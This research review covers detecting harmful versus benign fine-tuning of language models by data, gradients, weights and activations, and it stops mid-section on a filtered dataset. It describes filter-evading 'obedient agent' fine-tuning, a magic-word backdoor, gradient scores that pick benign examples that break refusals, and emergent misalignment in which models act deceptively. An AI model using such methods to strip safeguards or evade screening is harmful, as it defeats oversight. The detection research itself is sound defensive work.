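# Telling harmful fine-tuning from benign fine-tuning by data, gradients, weights and representations

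## What fine-tuning does to refusals, and what would count as a signature

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a new and usually much smaller set of examples. A company might train a general-purpose chat model on a few thousand of its own support conversations so that it answers in the house style. Fine-tuning is cheap and routine, and most chat models that people adapt this way have already had training meant to make them safe. Fine-tuning can undo part of that safety training. This happens very reliably when the new examples show the model answering harmful requests, and sometimes even when nothing in them looks harmful. Researchers want to know whether harmful fine-tuning leaves traces that ordinary fine-tuning does not, and where to look for them.

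### Models, training and refusals

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, its weights, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Developers first train the weights on huge amounts of text. They then align the model by training it on demonstrations of good answers, and on people's preferences between answers, until it follows instructions and keeps to the developer's rules. An aligned model answers ordinary questions but refuses a request for, say, working malware ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that").

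Fine-tuning starts from the aligned weights. Each training example pairs a request with a target answer, and the loss is higher when the model assigns that answer a lower probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of −ln 0.5, about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. The gradient lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, and training moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction. For example, with a slope of 2.0 and a step size (the learning rate) of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.50 − 0.01 × 2.0 = 0.48. At a given learning rate, an example's gradient therefore determines the direction and size of the weight change that training on it would cause. One pass through all the examples is an epoch.

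Many people train a LoRA adapter instead of updating all the weights. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes the adapter as two small matrices whose product serves as the weight update, while the original weights stay frozen. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it has two 4,096 × 16 matrices, which hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% as many.

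Unlike its weights, a model's hidden states, or activations, depend on the text it reads. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token. In an invented layer with only three numbers per vector, the last token of a request for malware might give (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) and the last token of a request for a recipe (0.1, 0.8, 0.2). If the malware request gives (0.4, 0.6, 0.2) after fine-tuning, the model now represents it more like the recipe request, and someone who can read the malware request's vectors from before and after fine-tuning can measure the shift.

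### Two numbers: ASR and AUROC

The usual measure of lost refusals is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, write it as

$$ASR = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{1}[\text{the judge finds the answer to } x \text{ unsafe}]$$

where H is the set of harmful requests. A model that complies with 66 requests out of 330 has an ASR of 20%.

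The weakness of ASR is that it depends on how answers are judged. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 openly harmful examples and scored the same answers in two ways. The ASR was 95.3% when they counted every answer that lacked a stock refusal phrase, and 65.8% when they counted only answers to which GPT-3.5 gave the top harm score. ASRs from different papers therefore aren't directly comparable.

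Unlike ASR, which describes a model, AUROC describes a detector. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Suppose a detector scores seven fine-tuned models. Three had harmful training and get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4; four had benign training and get 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The model at 0.9 scores higher than all four benign ones, and the models at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than three. The harmful model therefore scores higher in 10 of the 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Acting on the scores requires a threshold. Here, a threshold of 0.5 flags two of the three harmful models and one of the four benign ones, a false positive rate of 25%.

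### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, studied Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which had downloadable weights, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only by uploading data. They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate, the share of answers that scored 5, is an ASR with a strict judge.

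For the simplest attack, they took harmful requests with harmful answers from a public dataset, checked that none overlapped with the test set, and trained for five epochs. Ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, for under $0.20. The same ten examples raised Llama-2's rate from 0.3% to 50.0% in five gradient steps.

They then wrote ten conversations with no harmful content, in which the model adopts the name "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and opens its answers to harmless requests with a promise to obey. They designed the set to get past a provider's content filter, and it passed every filter they tried. For benign training they used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of general instructions with answers. Finally, they built a backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples, each with three "magic words" added to the request, mixed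 with 100 examples of refusals.

| Training set | Harmful answers in the data? | Simulated intent | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | yes | hostile | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 epochs | no | hostile | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | no | ordinary | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
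| Dolly | no | ordinary | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| 100 harmful examples with magic words, 100 refusals | yes | hostile | 1.8% → 4.2% (63.3% with the magic words) | not reported |

The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Some of the gap between the harmful rows and the Alpaca and Dolly rows comes from more intensive training on the harmful examples. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on the harmful examples for five epochs in batches of 10, and on the benign datasets for one epoch in batches of 128 at a lower learning rate. When they trained on Alpaca with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, refusals generally fell further.

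### Newer models

The result for harmful data also holds in newer models. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) trained five open models of roughly 3 to 8 billion weights on openly harmful data for 20 epochs. The models' ASRs started between 0.3% and 8.7%, and all five ended at 96% or 97%.

Benign data has much less consistent effects. Guo and colleagues trained on 100 Alpaca examples and updated all the weights, which raised ASR from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left the two models at 2.4% and 4.5%, below their starting rates. After LoRA training on 5,000 examples, ASR reached 44.8% for Llama but only 9.1% for Qwen. Full-weight training on the 100 examples also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad exam-style knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%. A developer who saw that drop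 would probably discard the model rather than deploy it.

LoRA doesn't always protect refusals, however. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used it to train Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on about 14,600 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, with five random seeds per setting. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every setting, though the score of the Llama model trained on Dolly ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed alone. Training the Llama model on the same questions with answers it had written itself did far less damage, so the unfamiliar answers seem to matter more than the mechanics of training.

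Vishnubhotla and colleagues, from the same group at Canada's National Research Council, then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights on five benign datasets, training until the models did each task well. Harmfulness generally rose in the first epoch or two and then fell back, and both 8-billion-weight models finished about where they had started. Only the smallest Llama ended more harmful on average. On two of the datasets, the models learned to answer everything, even harmful requests, with a single letter or word, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Some reported safety degradation may come from the same judging error.

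Differences in judges and tasks don't fully explain the disagreement. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial degradation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that was also one of the five datasets in the Canadian study, though the loss was smaller than after harmful training. Published fine-tuned models also give mixed results. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, gives Qwen3-8B a safety score of 5.60 and its medical fine-tune 4.50, with a larger drop, from 6.40 to 4.85, for the version with 32 billion weights. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts and finds that the medical model had fewer violations in seven of the pairs, which is what chance would give.

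Benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and how much depends on the training method, the amount of training, the model and the judge. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models, and much of it is in preprints.

### Three cases that need separate treatment

In the simplest case, most or all of the target answers comply with harmful requests, and anyone who reads a sample of the training set will see this. Such data also does the most damage for its size.

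Fine-tuning on benign data can also erode refusals as a side effect. Alpaca and Dolly are the standard datasets for this case. Some benign training examples erode refusals far more than others, and an attacker could deliberately select those.

The remaining case is harmful data inside a benign-looking corpus. Goel and colleagues build such mixtures from Alpaca, with a contamination rate (the share of harmful examples) of 1% to 9%. Even 1% of a 10,000-example corpus is 100 harmful examples, as many as the largest harmful set in the 2023 experiments. Performance on the ordinary task may not reveal them. After standard fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B won 80% of comparisons on Alpaca tasks at a 1% contamination rate and 79% at 9%. The harmful examples still weaken refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows ASR rising in Llama-2 and Mistral after training on maths, sentiment or code data, and rising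 further when harmful samples are added.

### Harmful data, harmful intent, harmful effect

In this literature, "harmful" can describe the data (the target answers comply with harmful requests), the trainer's intent (somebody wants the refusals gone), or the effect (the finished model complies more often than it did). These often occur together, but the table above shows that they don't always. The "obedient agent" set is hostile in intent and greatly increases compliance, but its text is clean. Fine-tuning on Alpaca also increases compliance, even though the text is clean and the user means no harm. The backdoored model was trained on openly harmful data, but it complied with only 4.2% of requests on an ordinary safety test because the test didn't contain the trigger words.

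Published models are just as mixed. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tests models from the public hub Hugging Face, including coding and function-calling models, safety filters, models trained on harmful data and models made expressly to stop refusing. Some were made by editing weights directly. When someone removes refusals this way, there may be no training set to inspect, even if the intent is clear.

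So a detector for one kind of harm may miss another. The "obedient agent" set contains no harmful text for a filter to flag, and a test of the finished model's refusals misses the backdoor. Intent is the hardest to detect, since two people can run the same Alpaca training, one to build an assistant and the other to weaken a model, and end up with the same weights.

This report classifies fine-tuning by its training data, regardless of the effect on refusals. Harmful fine-tuning trains a model on answers that comply with harmful requests, while benign fine-tuning uses data without harmful content. A signature is a measurable property that differs between the two. Under these definitions, a detector that flags an Alpaca-trained model with weakened refusals has raised a false alarm, though the flag would be correct if the goal were to catch unsafe models. An AUROC therefore can't be interpreted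 without knowing whether positive cases were defined by harmful training data or by unsafe behavior.

Testing a signature also requires comparing harmful and benign runs that were trained in the same way. Every fine-tuning run changes the weights, and longer or more aggressive runs generally change them more. If a study's harmful runs had more epochs or a higher learning rate than its benign ones, a detector could score well by measuring the amount of training. The cleanest design varies only the content of the examples and keeps the base model (the trusted model before fine-tuning), the number of examples and the training settings the same.

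### Four places to look

| Place | What someone examines | Training data | Base model's weights | Fine-tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | the text of the requests and answers | needed | not needed | not needed |
| Gradients | the weight change that each example would cause | needed | needed | not needed |
| Weights | the fine-tuned weights minus the base model's | not needed | needed | needed |
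| Activations | hidden states of both models on the same prompts | not needed | needed | needed |

The table gives the usual requirements, but activations can also be used before any fine-tuning. A provider that holds the training data can run each example through the base model and look at the hidden states, which requires only the data and the base weights. With a published LoRA adapter, the product of its two matrices is already the weight difference, so no subtraction is needed.

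In practice, access to the data and weights varies. A company that fine-tunes models for customers through an API sees the uploaded data and has the weights from before and after fine-tuning. Its customers can change a model without direct access to its parameters, as a Stanford HAI policy brief notes. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model from a public hub has its weights and often the base model too, but may have to rely on the uploader's description of the training data.

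## Scoring examples by gradient similarity to known harmful ones

Anyone with the training data and the base model can compute an example's gradient before training on it. If that gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of a known harmful example, training on either one should change the model in a similar way, even if the two texts are unrelated. In 2024 He and colleagues used this similarity to score examples in Alpaca and Dolly and find the benign ones most likely to weaken refusals. Their method is a form of data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributes to a behavior.

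This method adapts *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which starts from a few examples of a skill, such as reasoning, and searches a large collection for the training examples whose gradients would improve that skill most. Training on the top-scoring 5% often beat training on the whole collection. The version by He and colleagues starts from harmful answers instead.

### From a dot product to a predicted fall in loss

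Let θ stand for all the model's weights, ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on an example z, and g(z) for the gradient of that loss. One training step on z, with learning rate η, moves the weights to

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g(z)$$

The goal is to predict what this step does to the loss on a different example z′, a harmful request with an answer that complies. For a small step, the loss on z′ changes by roughly its slope in each weight times the distance that weight moved, summed over all the weights. This is the first-order Taylor approximation:

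$$\ell(z';\theta') \approx \ell(z';\theta) + \langle g(z'),\, \theta' - \theta\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. Since θ′ − θ = −η g(z),

$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\langle g(z),\, g(z')\rangle$$

The left side is the drop in loss on the harmful example, so a large positive dot product predicts that training on z will make compliance more likely, whatever z is about.

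In an invented model with two weights and a learning rate of 0.1, the harmful example has the gradient (0.6, −0.2) and a recipe has the gradient (0.5, 0.1). Their dot product is 0.6 × 0.5 + (−0.2) × 0.1 = 0.28, so one training step on the recipe should lower the loss on the harmful example by about 0.028. A poem with the gradient (−0.4, 0.3) has a dot product of −0.30, so a step on the poem should raise the harmful example's loss by about 0.030.

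The prediction is for one small step of plain gradient descent on one example. Most real fine-tuning uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step according to that weight's past gradients, and each step usually averages the gradients of a whole batch. Xia and colleagues adapted their score to Adam and summed it over several checkpoints from a short trial run. He and colleagues used only the gradients at the start of training, then trained for 25 steps (five epochs on 100 examples in batches of 20). By the later steps, the weights had moved away from the starting values used to compute the score.

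### Normalization and the ten-token limit

An example's gradient is the average of the gradients of its answer tokens. Token gradients that point in different directions partly cancel, so long answers tend to have small gradients and short answers large ones. Xia and colleagues found that raw dot products heavily favored short examples for this reason, and that models trained on the resulting selections did markedly worse. They therefore normalized each gradient (divided it by its size) before taking the dot product. He and colleagues found the same bias and did the same.

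For example, suppose the harmful gradient is (1, 0). A short answer with gradient (4, 3) has a dot product of 4 with it, while a long answer with gradient (1, 0) has a dot product of only 1, even though its gradient points in exactly the harmful direction. Normalizing by the size of each answer's gradient, 5 for the short answer and 1 for the long one, gives scores of 0.8 and 1.0.

Gradient-based scores can be extremely biased toward short answers. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) scored examples by the dot product of each gradient with itself, which is its squared size. Over 90% of the top examples had exceptionally short answers. Training on such examples did break refusals, but the model then tended to answer harmful questions in a word or two, which limits the practical harm.

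He and colleagues also computed the loss over only the first ten tokens of each answer. Those tokens usually show whether a model is refusing ("I'm sorry, but...") or helping, and the gradients were more informative that way. Ten tokens worked better than five. In one comparison, training on the 100 top-scoring examples gave an ASR of 44.8% when the scoring used five tokens and 54.8% when it used ten. However, an answer that opens harmlessly and turns harmful in its third paragraph would be scored only on its opening.

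### The two-sided score

To use the score, He and colleagues needed two anchor sets, small groups of known examples against which to compare all the others. For the harmful anchor set they took ten requests about illegal activities, with compliant answers, from the harmful data that Qi and colleagues had used in 2023. The safe anchor set has the same ten requests, paired with refusals or with explanations of why the model won't help. Averaging the gradients within each set gives two vectors, g_harm and g_safe, and each candidate example z gets the score

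$$s(z) = \langle g(z),\, g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g(z),\, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle = \langle g(z),\, g_{\text{harm}} - g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

Because of the averaging, each candidate needs only two comparisons, however many anchors there are.

The first term estimates how much training on z would lower the loss on harmful answers, and the second does the same for refusals of the same requests. Because both anchor sets contain the same requests, subtracting should cancel much of what their gradients share, such as the effect of the topic, and leave the direction that separates complying from refusing.

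Suppose example A has a dot product of 0.30 with the harmful anchor and 0.28 with the safe one, and example B has 0.20 and 0.05. A one-sided score, which uses only the harmful anchor, ranks A first. A two-sided score, which subtracts the dot product with the safe anchor, gives A 0.02 and B 0.15. It ranks B first because training on A would reinforce refusals almost as much as compliance. Real similarities are much smaller than these. Random benign examples had an average cosine similarity (the dot product of two normalized vectors) of about −0.04 with the harmful gradients.

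He and colleagues also tried a simpler match that uses no gradients. They ran each example through the base model, took the final hidden state of the last token in the answer, and picked the benign examples whose vectors had the highest cosine similarity to those of the harmful anchors. This version uses no safe anchors and takes much less compute, because computing a gradient requires a backward pass after the forward pass that produces the hidden states.

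### Results on Llama-2-7B-Chat

Before scoring, He and colleagues filtered Alpaca and Dolly by keyword matching to remove examples with malicious prompts, explicitly harmful content or refusals. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring remaining examples, repeated the training with five random seeds, and tested each model on 520 harmful instructions with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The table gives the average ASR, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

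| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% (8.6) | 8.2% (5.0) |
| 100 examples chosen by two-sided gradient score | 66.5% (5.5) | 53.3% (17.4) |
| 100 examples chosen by hidden-state match | 71.0% (2.0) | 31.8% (6.0) |
| Full dataset | 34.6% (9.2) | 44.8% (8.2) |

The ASR was 0% before fine-tuning and 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful examples. On Alpaca, either kind of selection found 100 benign examples that raised it about as much. Many of the benign examples were lists or simple maths questions. The full-dataset runs aren't directly comparable, because they used one epoch and a batch size of 128.

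The hidden-state match did slightly better than the gradient score on Alpaca and much worse on Dolly. Gradient selection on Dolly also varied widely between seeds, and one standard deviation either side of the average spanned 36% to 71%. A single run could therefore make the method look either mediocre or as effective as harmful data.

Guan and colleagues reran the two-sided selection on the same model, using the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 experiments and GPT-4 as the judge. They reported the average harm score on a scale from 1 to 5 instead of an ASR. Training on selected Alpaca examples gave a score of 3.52, against 1.13 for random ones and 3.55 for openly harmful data. On Dolly, the selected examples gave 3.40 and random ones 1.21. The effect therefore appeared again with a different research group, test set and judge. However, Guan and colleagues doubted its value to an attacker,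 because a model trained on only 100 examples usually does ordinary tasks badly and users would probably abandon it. On a general test of helpfulness, the model's score fell from 5.40 to 4.06 after training on the selected Alpaca examples and to 3.61 after training on random ones.

These experiments test whether the score predicts damage to refusals. They don't test whether it separates harmful training data from benign data, because the keyword filter had already removed openly harmful examples from the pool. The results are discouraging for that second task, though. If a list of motivational tips can have a gradient similar to a harmful example's, a high score isn't good evidence that the dataset contains harmful content.

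### The warning in the one-sided score

If only similarity to harmful gradients mattered, the least similar examples should be the safest to train on. He and colleagues tested this by also fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-ranked examples.

| Dataset | Score | ASR, top 100 | ASR, bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | harmful anchor only | 46.6% (17.2) | 53.1% (10.5) |
| Alpaca | two-sided | 66.5% (5.5) | 3.8% (1.3) |
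| Dolly | harmful anchor only | 4.9% (1.2) | 47.9% (16.1) |
| Dolly | two-sided | 53.3% (17.4) | 17.5% (12.0) |

When the score used only the harmful anchor, fine-tuning on the Alpaca examples it ranked safest gave an attack success rate of 53.1%, four times the rate for random examples. On Dolly, the 100 examples this score ranked most harmful did less damage than random examples, and the 100 it ranked safest did nearly as much as the 100 that the two-sided score ranked most harmful.

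He and colleagues suspected that the one-sided score misses confounding factors. One possible factor, judging by the two-sided formula, is an example's effect on refusals. An example C with a dot product of −0.10 with the harmful anchor and −0.20 with the safe one would rank last on the one-sided score, behind A and B. Training on C would make harmful answers slightly less likely, but it would reduce refusals more, shifting the balance toward compliance. Its two-sided score is 0.10, well above A's 0.02.

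The safe anchors fix most of this, but a low score still doesn't guarantee safety. The bottom 100 Dolly examples on the two-sided score gave 17.5%, about twice the rate for random examples, although the spread is large enough that the difference may be noise. The ranking worked better on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the top 100 gave 53.4%, random examples 41.0% and the bottom 100 19.4%. Accuracy on a maths test was 21.0%, 21.0% and 19.2% respectively, so choosing the low-scoring problems reduced it only slightly.

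The hidden-state match failed on GSM8K, where its top 100 examples gave 18.3% and its bottom 100 gave 47.3%, the reverse of the intended order. He and colleagues' explanation is that hidden states describe how the model represents a text, which need not correspond to the weight update that training on the text would cause.

### Sensitivity to the anchors and the training settings

The number and type of harmful anchors matter a great deal. When He and colleagues used five harmful anchors instead of ten, the ASR for the top 100 fell from 54.8% to 17.1%. With ten hate-speech requests in place of the illegal-activity ones, the ASR for the top 100 was between 24.1% and 40.2%, depending on which refusals made up the safe set. The bottom 100 stayed between 6.7% and 11.1%, so the top-ranked examples were still more harmful than the bottom-ranked ones, but the method was much worse at finding the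 most damaging examples. He and colleagues suspected that anchors from a single category work better than a varied set because averaging very different gradients adds noise.

Guan and colleagues mainly criticized this dependence on anchors, and proposed a score that uses none. It combines the size of an example's own gradient with the length of its answer, so that very short answers no longer dominate. In their tests it did about as well as the two-sided score on Alpaca (an average harm of 3.47 against 3.52) and somewhat better on Dolly (3.71 against 3.40). However, the score is no longer tied to harmful behavior. A large gradient shows that an example is unusual for the model, but the Taylor step gives no reason to expect unusual examples in particular to make compliance more likely.

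Batch size also affects the results. After one epoch in batches of 20, the top 100 examples gave 48.8% and the bottom 100 gave 7.3%. In batches of 10, they gave 55.8% and 23.5%. Smaller batches make training more like the one-example step in the derivation, which would explain why the top examples did more harm. They also double the number of steps per epoch, which may be why the bottom examples did more harm too. Someone who screens a dataset with this score would need to know how the model will be trained on it, because an example that does little harm in one training run may do more in another.

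### Transfer to other models

He and colleagues reused the 100 Alpaca examples that they had selected with Llama-2-7B-Chat to fine-tune three other models, without computing any new scores.

| Fine-tuned model | Random | Gradient selection | Hidden-state selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.8% (8.5) | 61.8% (4.0) | 71.8% (3.6) |
| Llama-3-8B-Chat | 25.9% (3.4) | 43.3% (11.3) | 57.0% (9.5) |
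| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 34.2% (8.0) | 48.8% (7.5) | 49.3% (5.1) |

The selected examples did more damage than random ones in every case, so a provider could in principle screen data for one model with gradients from another. The advantage over random selection was 53.5 percentage points on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which supplied the gradients, but fell to 33.0 on a larger Llama-2 chat model, 17.4 on Llama-3 and 14.6 on Gemma. It fell partly because random examples already did more damage to the other models and because Gemma's training used a lower learning rate.

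All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, and random data can do far more damage to a newer one. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same number of epochs, learning rate and batch size as He and colleagues. Training on 100 random Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 76.2%, and training on the 100 with the lowest similarity to harmful gradients gave 52.7%. Training the model on 10,000 refusals beforehand didn't change these results much, with an ASR of 63.4% for random examples and 54.6% for the lowest-ranked ones. Guo and colleagues concluded that the direction of the gradients affects how badly refusals fail, but that refusals can fail without any unusual examples.

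That conclusion is well supported for random data, since a random sample was enough to break the model. It is less well supported for the two-sided score. Guo and colleagues ranked examples by similarity to harmful gradients alone, and the bottom of that ranking had already produced 53.1% on Llama-2. They didn't test whether subtracting the refusal gradients would have found safer examples in Llama-3.1. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues later reran the two-sided score in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), as a baseline for filtering a much larger dataset of 939,343 examples. Their own method computes gradients over whole documents instead of the first ten answer tokens.

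## Tracing safety loss through a million training examples

He and colleagues looked for 100 damaging examples in datasets of modest size. A developer who turns a raw model into an assistant may train it on close to a million examples, too many to store a full gradient for each. Reddy and colleagues developed SimpleLoRIF, which compresses the gradients, to filter Tulu 3, a widely used open dataset of 939,343 examples. Without compression, even a small model of about 600 million weights would produce gradients containing about 560 trillion numbers, which would take up more than a petabyte at two bytes each.

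### From influence functions to TracIn

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017) applied to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how the loss on a test case z′ would change if training had given one example z slightly more weight and then run to completion. With g for the gradients as before, the estimate is proportional to

$$g(z')^\top H^{-1} g(z)$$

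H is the Hessian, a matrix of how quickly the slope of the loss along each weight changes as each weight moves. Where the loss curves sharply along a weight, gradients from the other training examples push the weight back after a small move, so the inverse Hessian shrinks that weight's contribution to the dot product.

Suppose a model has two weights, with a curvature of 4 in the first and 1 in the second. The test case has the gradient (0.5, 0.2), example A has (0.4, 0.1), and example B has (0.1, 0.6). The plain dot products with the test gradient are 0.22 for A and 0.17 for B. Dividing each weight's term by its curvature gives 0.07 for A and 0.13 for B, so B becomes more influential than A.

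The full Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights would have 64 billion billion entries. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which leaves the Hessian out. At each of several checkpoints saved during training, TracIn multiplies the learning rate by the plain dot product of the gradients, then adds up the results. Each term is the Taylor approximation of the drop in loss from one training step.

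In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) kept an approximate Hessian and compressed the gradients instead. They tested the method on models with up to 70 billion weights and on up to 3.8 million training examples. It needed up to 20 times less storage than LoGRA, an earlier compression method, and its attributions were at least as good. SimpleLoRIF is a stripped-down version of LoRIF.

### How SimpleLoRIF compresses a gradient

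A linear layer multiplies each token's input vector by a weight matrix. The gradient for that matrix is a sum over tokens, and each token contributes the outer product of two vectors: the layer's input x and the gradient δ at the layer's output. (An outer product multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a table.) SimpleLoRIF shortens both vectors to 32 numbers with fixed random matrices P before multiplying them:

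$$M = \sum_{t} \left(P_{\text{out}}^\top \delta_t\right)\left(P_{\text{in}}^\top x_t\right)^\top$$

M has 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries, while the full gradient for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer has 16.8 million. Random projections of this kind preserve dot products on average, so similar gradients should remain similar after compression.

Next, SimpleLoRIF replaces M with the closest outer product of two vectors, u and v, which takes 64 numbers to store instead of 1,024. The dot product of two such tables equals (u · u′)(v · v′), so SimpleLoRIF can compare two examples without rebuilding their tables. Suppose u = (3, 1) and v = (0.2, 0.1) for one example, and u′ = (1, 2) and v′ = (0.5, 0.1) for another. Then u · u′ = 5 and v · v′ = 0.11, so the similarity is 0.55. The full score adds these products over all the layers in use.

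SimpleLoRIF uses only the layers in the last four transformer blocks, the repeated groups of layers that make up the model. A backward pass starts at the output and works toward the input, so it can stop after four blocks. Reddy and colleagues report a speedup of about 92% from this. They chose four blocks by testing how well gradient similarity predicted which maths problems a model would newly solve after training. Four blocks gave an AUROC of 0.684 and two gave 0.65, while six or eight added little. The choice is therefore based on a modest score in a test that did not involve refusals.

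They also dropped LoRIF's Hessian correction, arguing that they only needed to rank examples. That argument isn't sufficient by itself, since curvature can change a ranking, as it did for examples A and B. Experiments have to test whether the simpler score is good enough.

### A test on insecure code

Reddy and colleagues first tried the method on a case where the training data and the resulting harm look unrelated. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained security holes. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed hostile views in conversations that weren't about programming. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

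This spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehavior is called emergent misalignment. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), affected models can still refuse direct harmful requests, so an ordinary ASR test might miss the problem. Later researchers reproduced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations, and even with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven across test questions. It also fits poorly into a division between harmful and benign fine-tuning, because the requests are harmless but the answers are harmful.

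For the test, Reddy and colleagues took 6,000 insecure and 6,000 matched secure examples from the original study. They used two models already fine-tuned on insecure code, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, and asked each one free-form questions unrelated to code. After a Claude model reviewed the answers, the researchers kept only the clearly misaligned ones. They scored each code example by the average similarity between its gradient and those of the harmful answers. They repeated the test with gradients from the models before the insecure-code training, and again with the two models' harmful answers swapped.

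| Model that supplied the gradients | Model that gave the harmful answers | AUROC before insecure-code training | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

Mistral's AUROC of 0.865 is strong, but Qwen's 0.604 is weak. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the secure examples would catch about 47% of the insecure ones for Mistral and about 10% for Qwen. With 6,000 examples per group, sampling noise alone would rarely move an AUROC more than 0.01 from 0.5, so it doesn't explain the Qwen result. But the untrained Mistral model's AUROC was already 0.07 below 0.5, so a departure nearly as large as the trained Qwen model's 0.10 can evidently come from something other than emergent misalignment.

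The swapped answers make the signal look even less dependable. When Qwen's gradients were compared with Mistral's harmful answers, the order reversed, and secure code usually scored higher than insecure code. Before insecure-code training, every AUROC was between 0.43 and 0.56. Reddy and colleagues also tried five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder without insecure-code training, and the AUROC rose from 0.507 for the smallest to 0.590 at 14 billion weights, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion. This version of the test therefore works, if at all, only after insecure-code training, so it could help someone trace a misbehaving model back to its training data but wouldn't have flagged the data beforehand.

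*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) addressed a different question but found a gradient difference before any insecure-code training. Giordani compared gradients from one attention layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 400 insecure-code examples and 400 examples from the educational set, which has the same answers but different requests. After Giordani subtracted the average gradient from each, gradients within a set tended to be similar, while gradients from different sets were often unrelated or pointed in opposite directions. Giordani took this as a sign that the model learns something about intent from the request, as well as the code itself.

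Subtracting the average produces much of that opposition. Suppose the average gradient is (3, 1) in one set and (3, 2) in the other. The two are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. The average over both sets is (3, 1.5), and subtracting it leaves (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5), which point in opposite directions. Any consistent difference between two equal-sized sets has this effect, including the standard note in the educational requests that the code is intentionally vulnerable. Giordani warns that structural differences between the datasets could explain the pattern. The experiment shows that the request affects the gradient even when the answer is the same, but it doesn't show that the insecure-code gradients point toward harmful behavior in general.

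### SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues then used SimpleLoRIF as a filter. Their target set was 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safe and unsafe responses. They computed all the gradients with Qwen 3 0.6B, which took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs for all of Tulu 3. They grouped the unsafe answers into clusters and scored each training example by its similarity to the nearest cluster's average. They then removed the highest-scoring 20% of examples, about 188,000, and called the remaining dataset SafeTulu.

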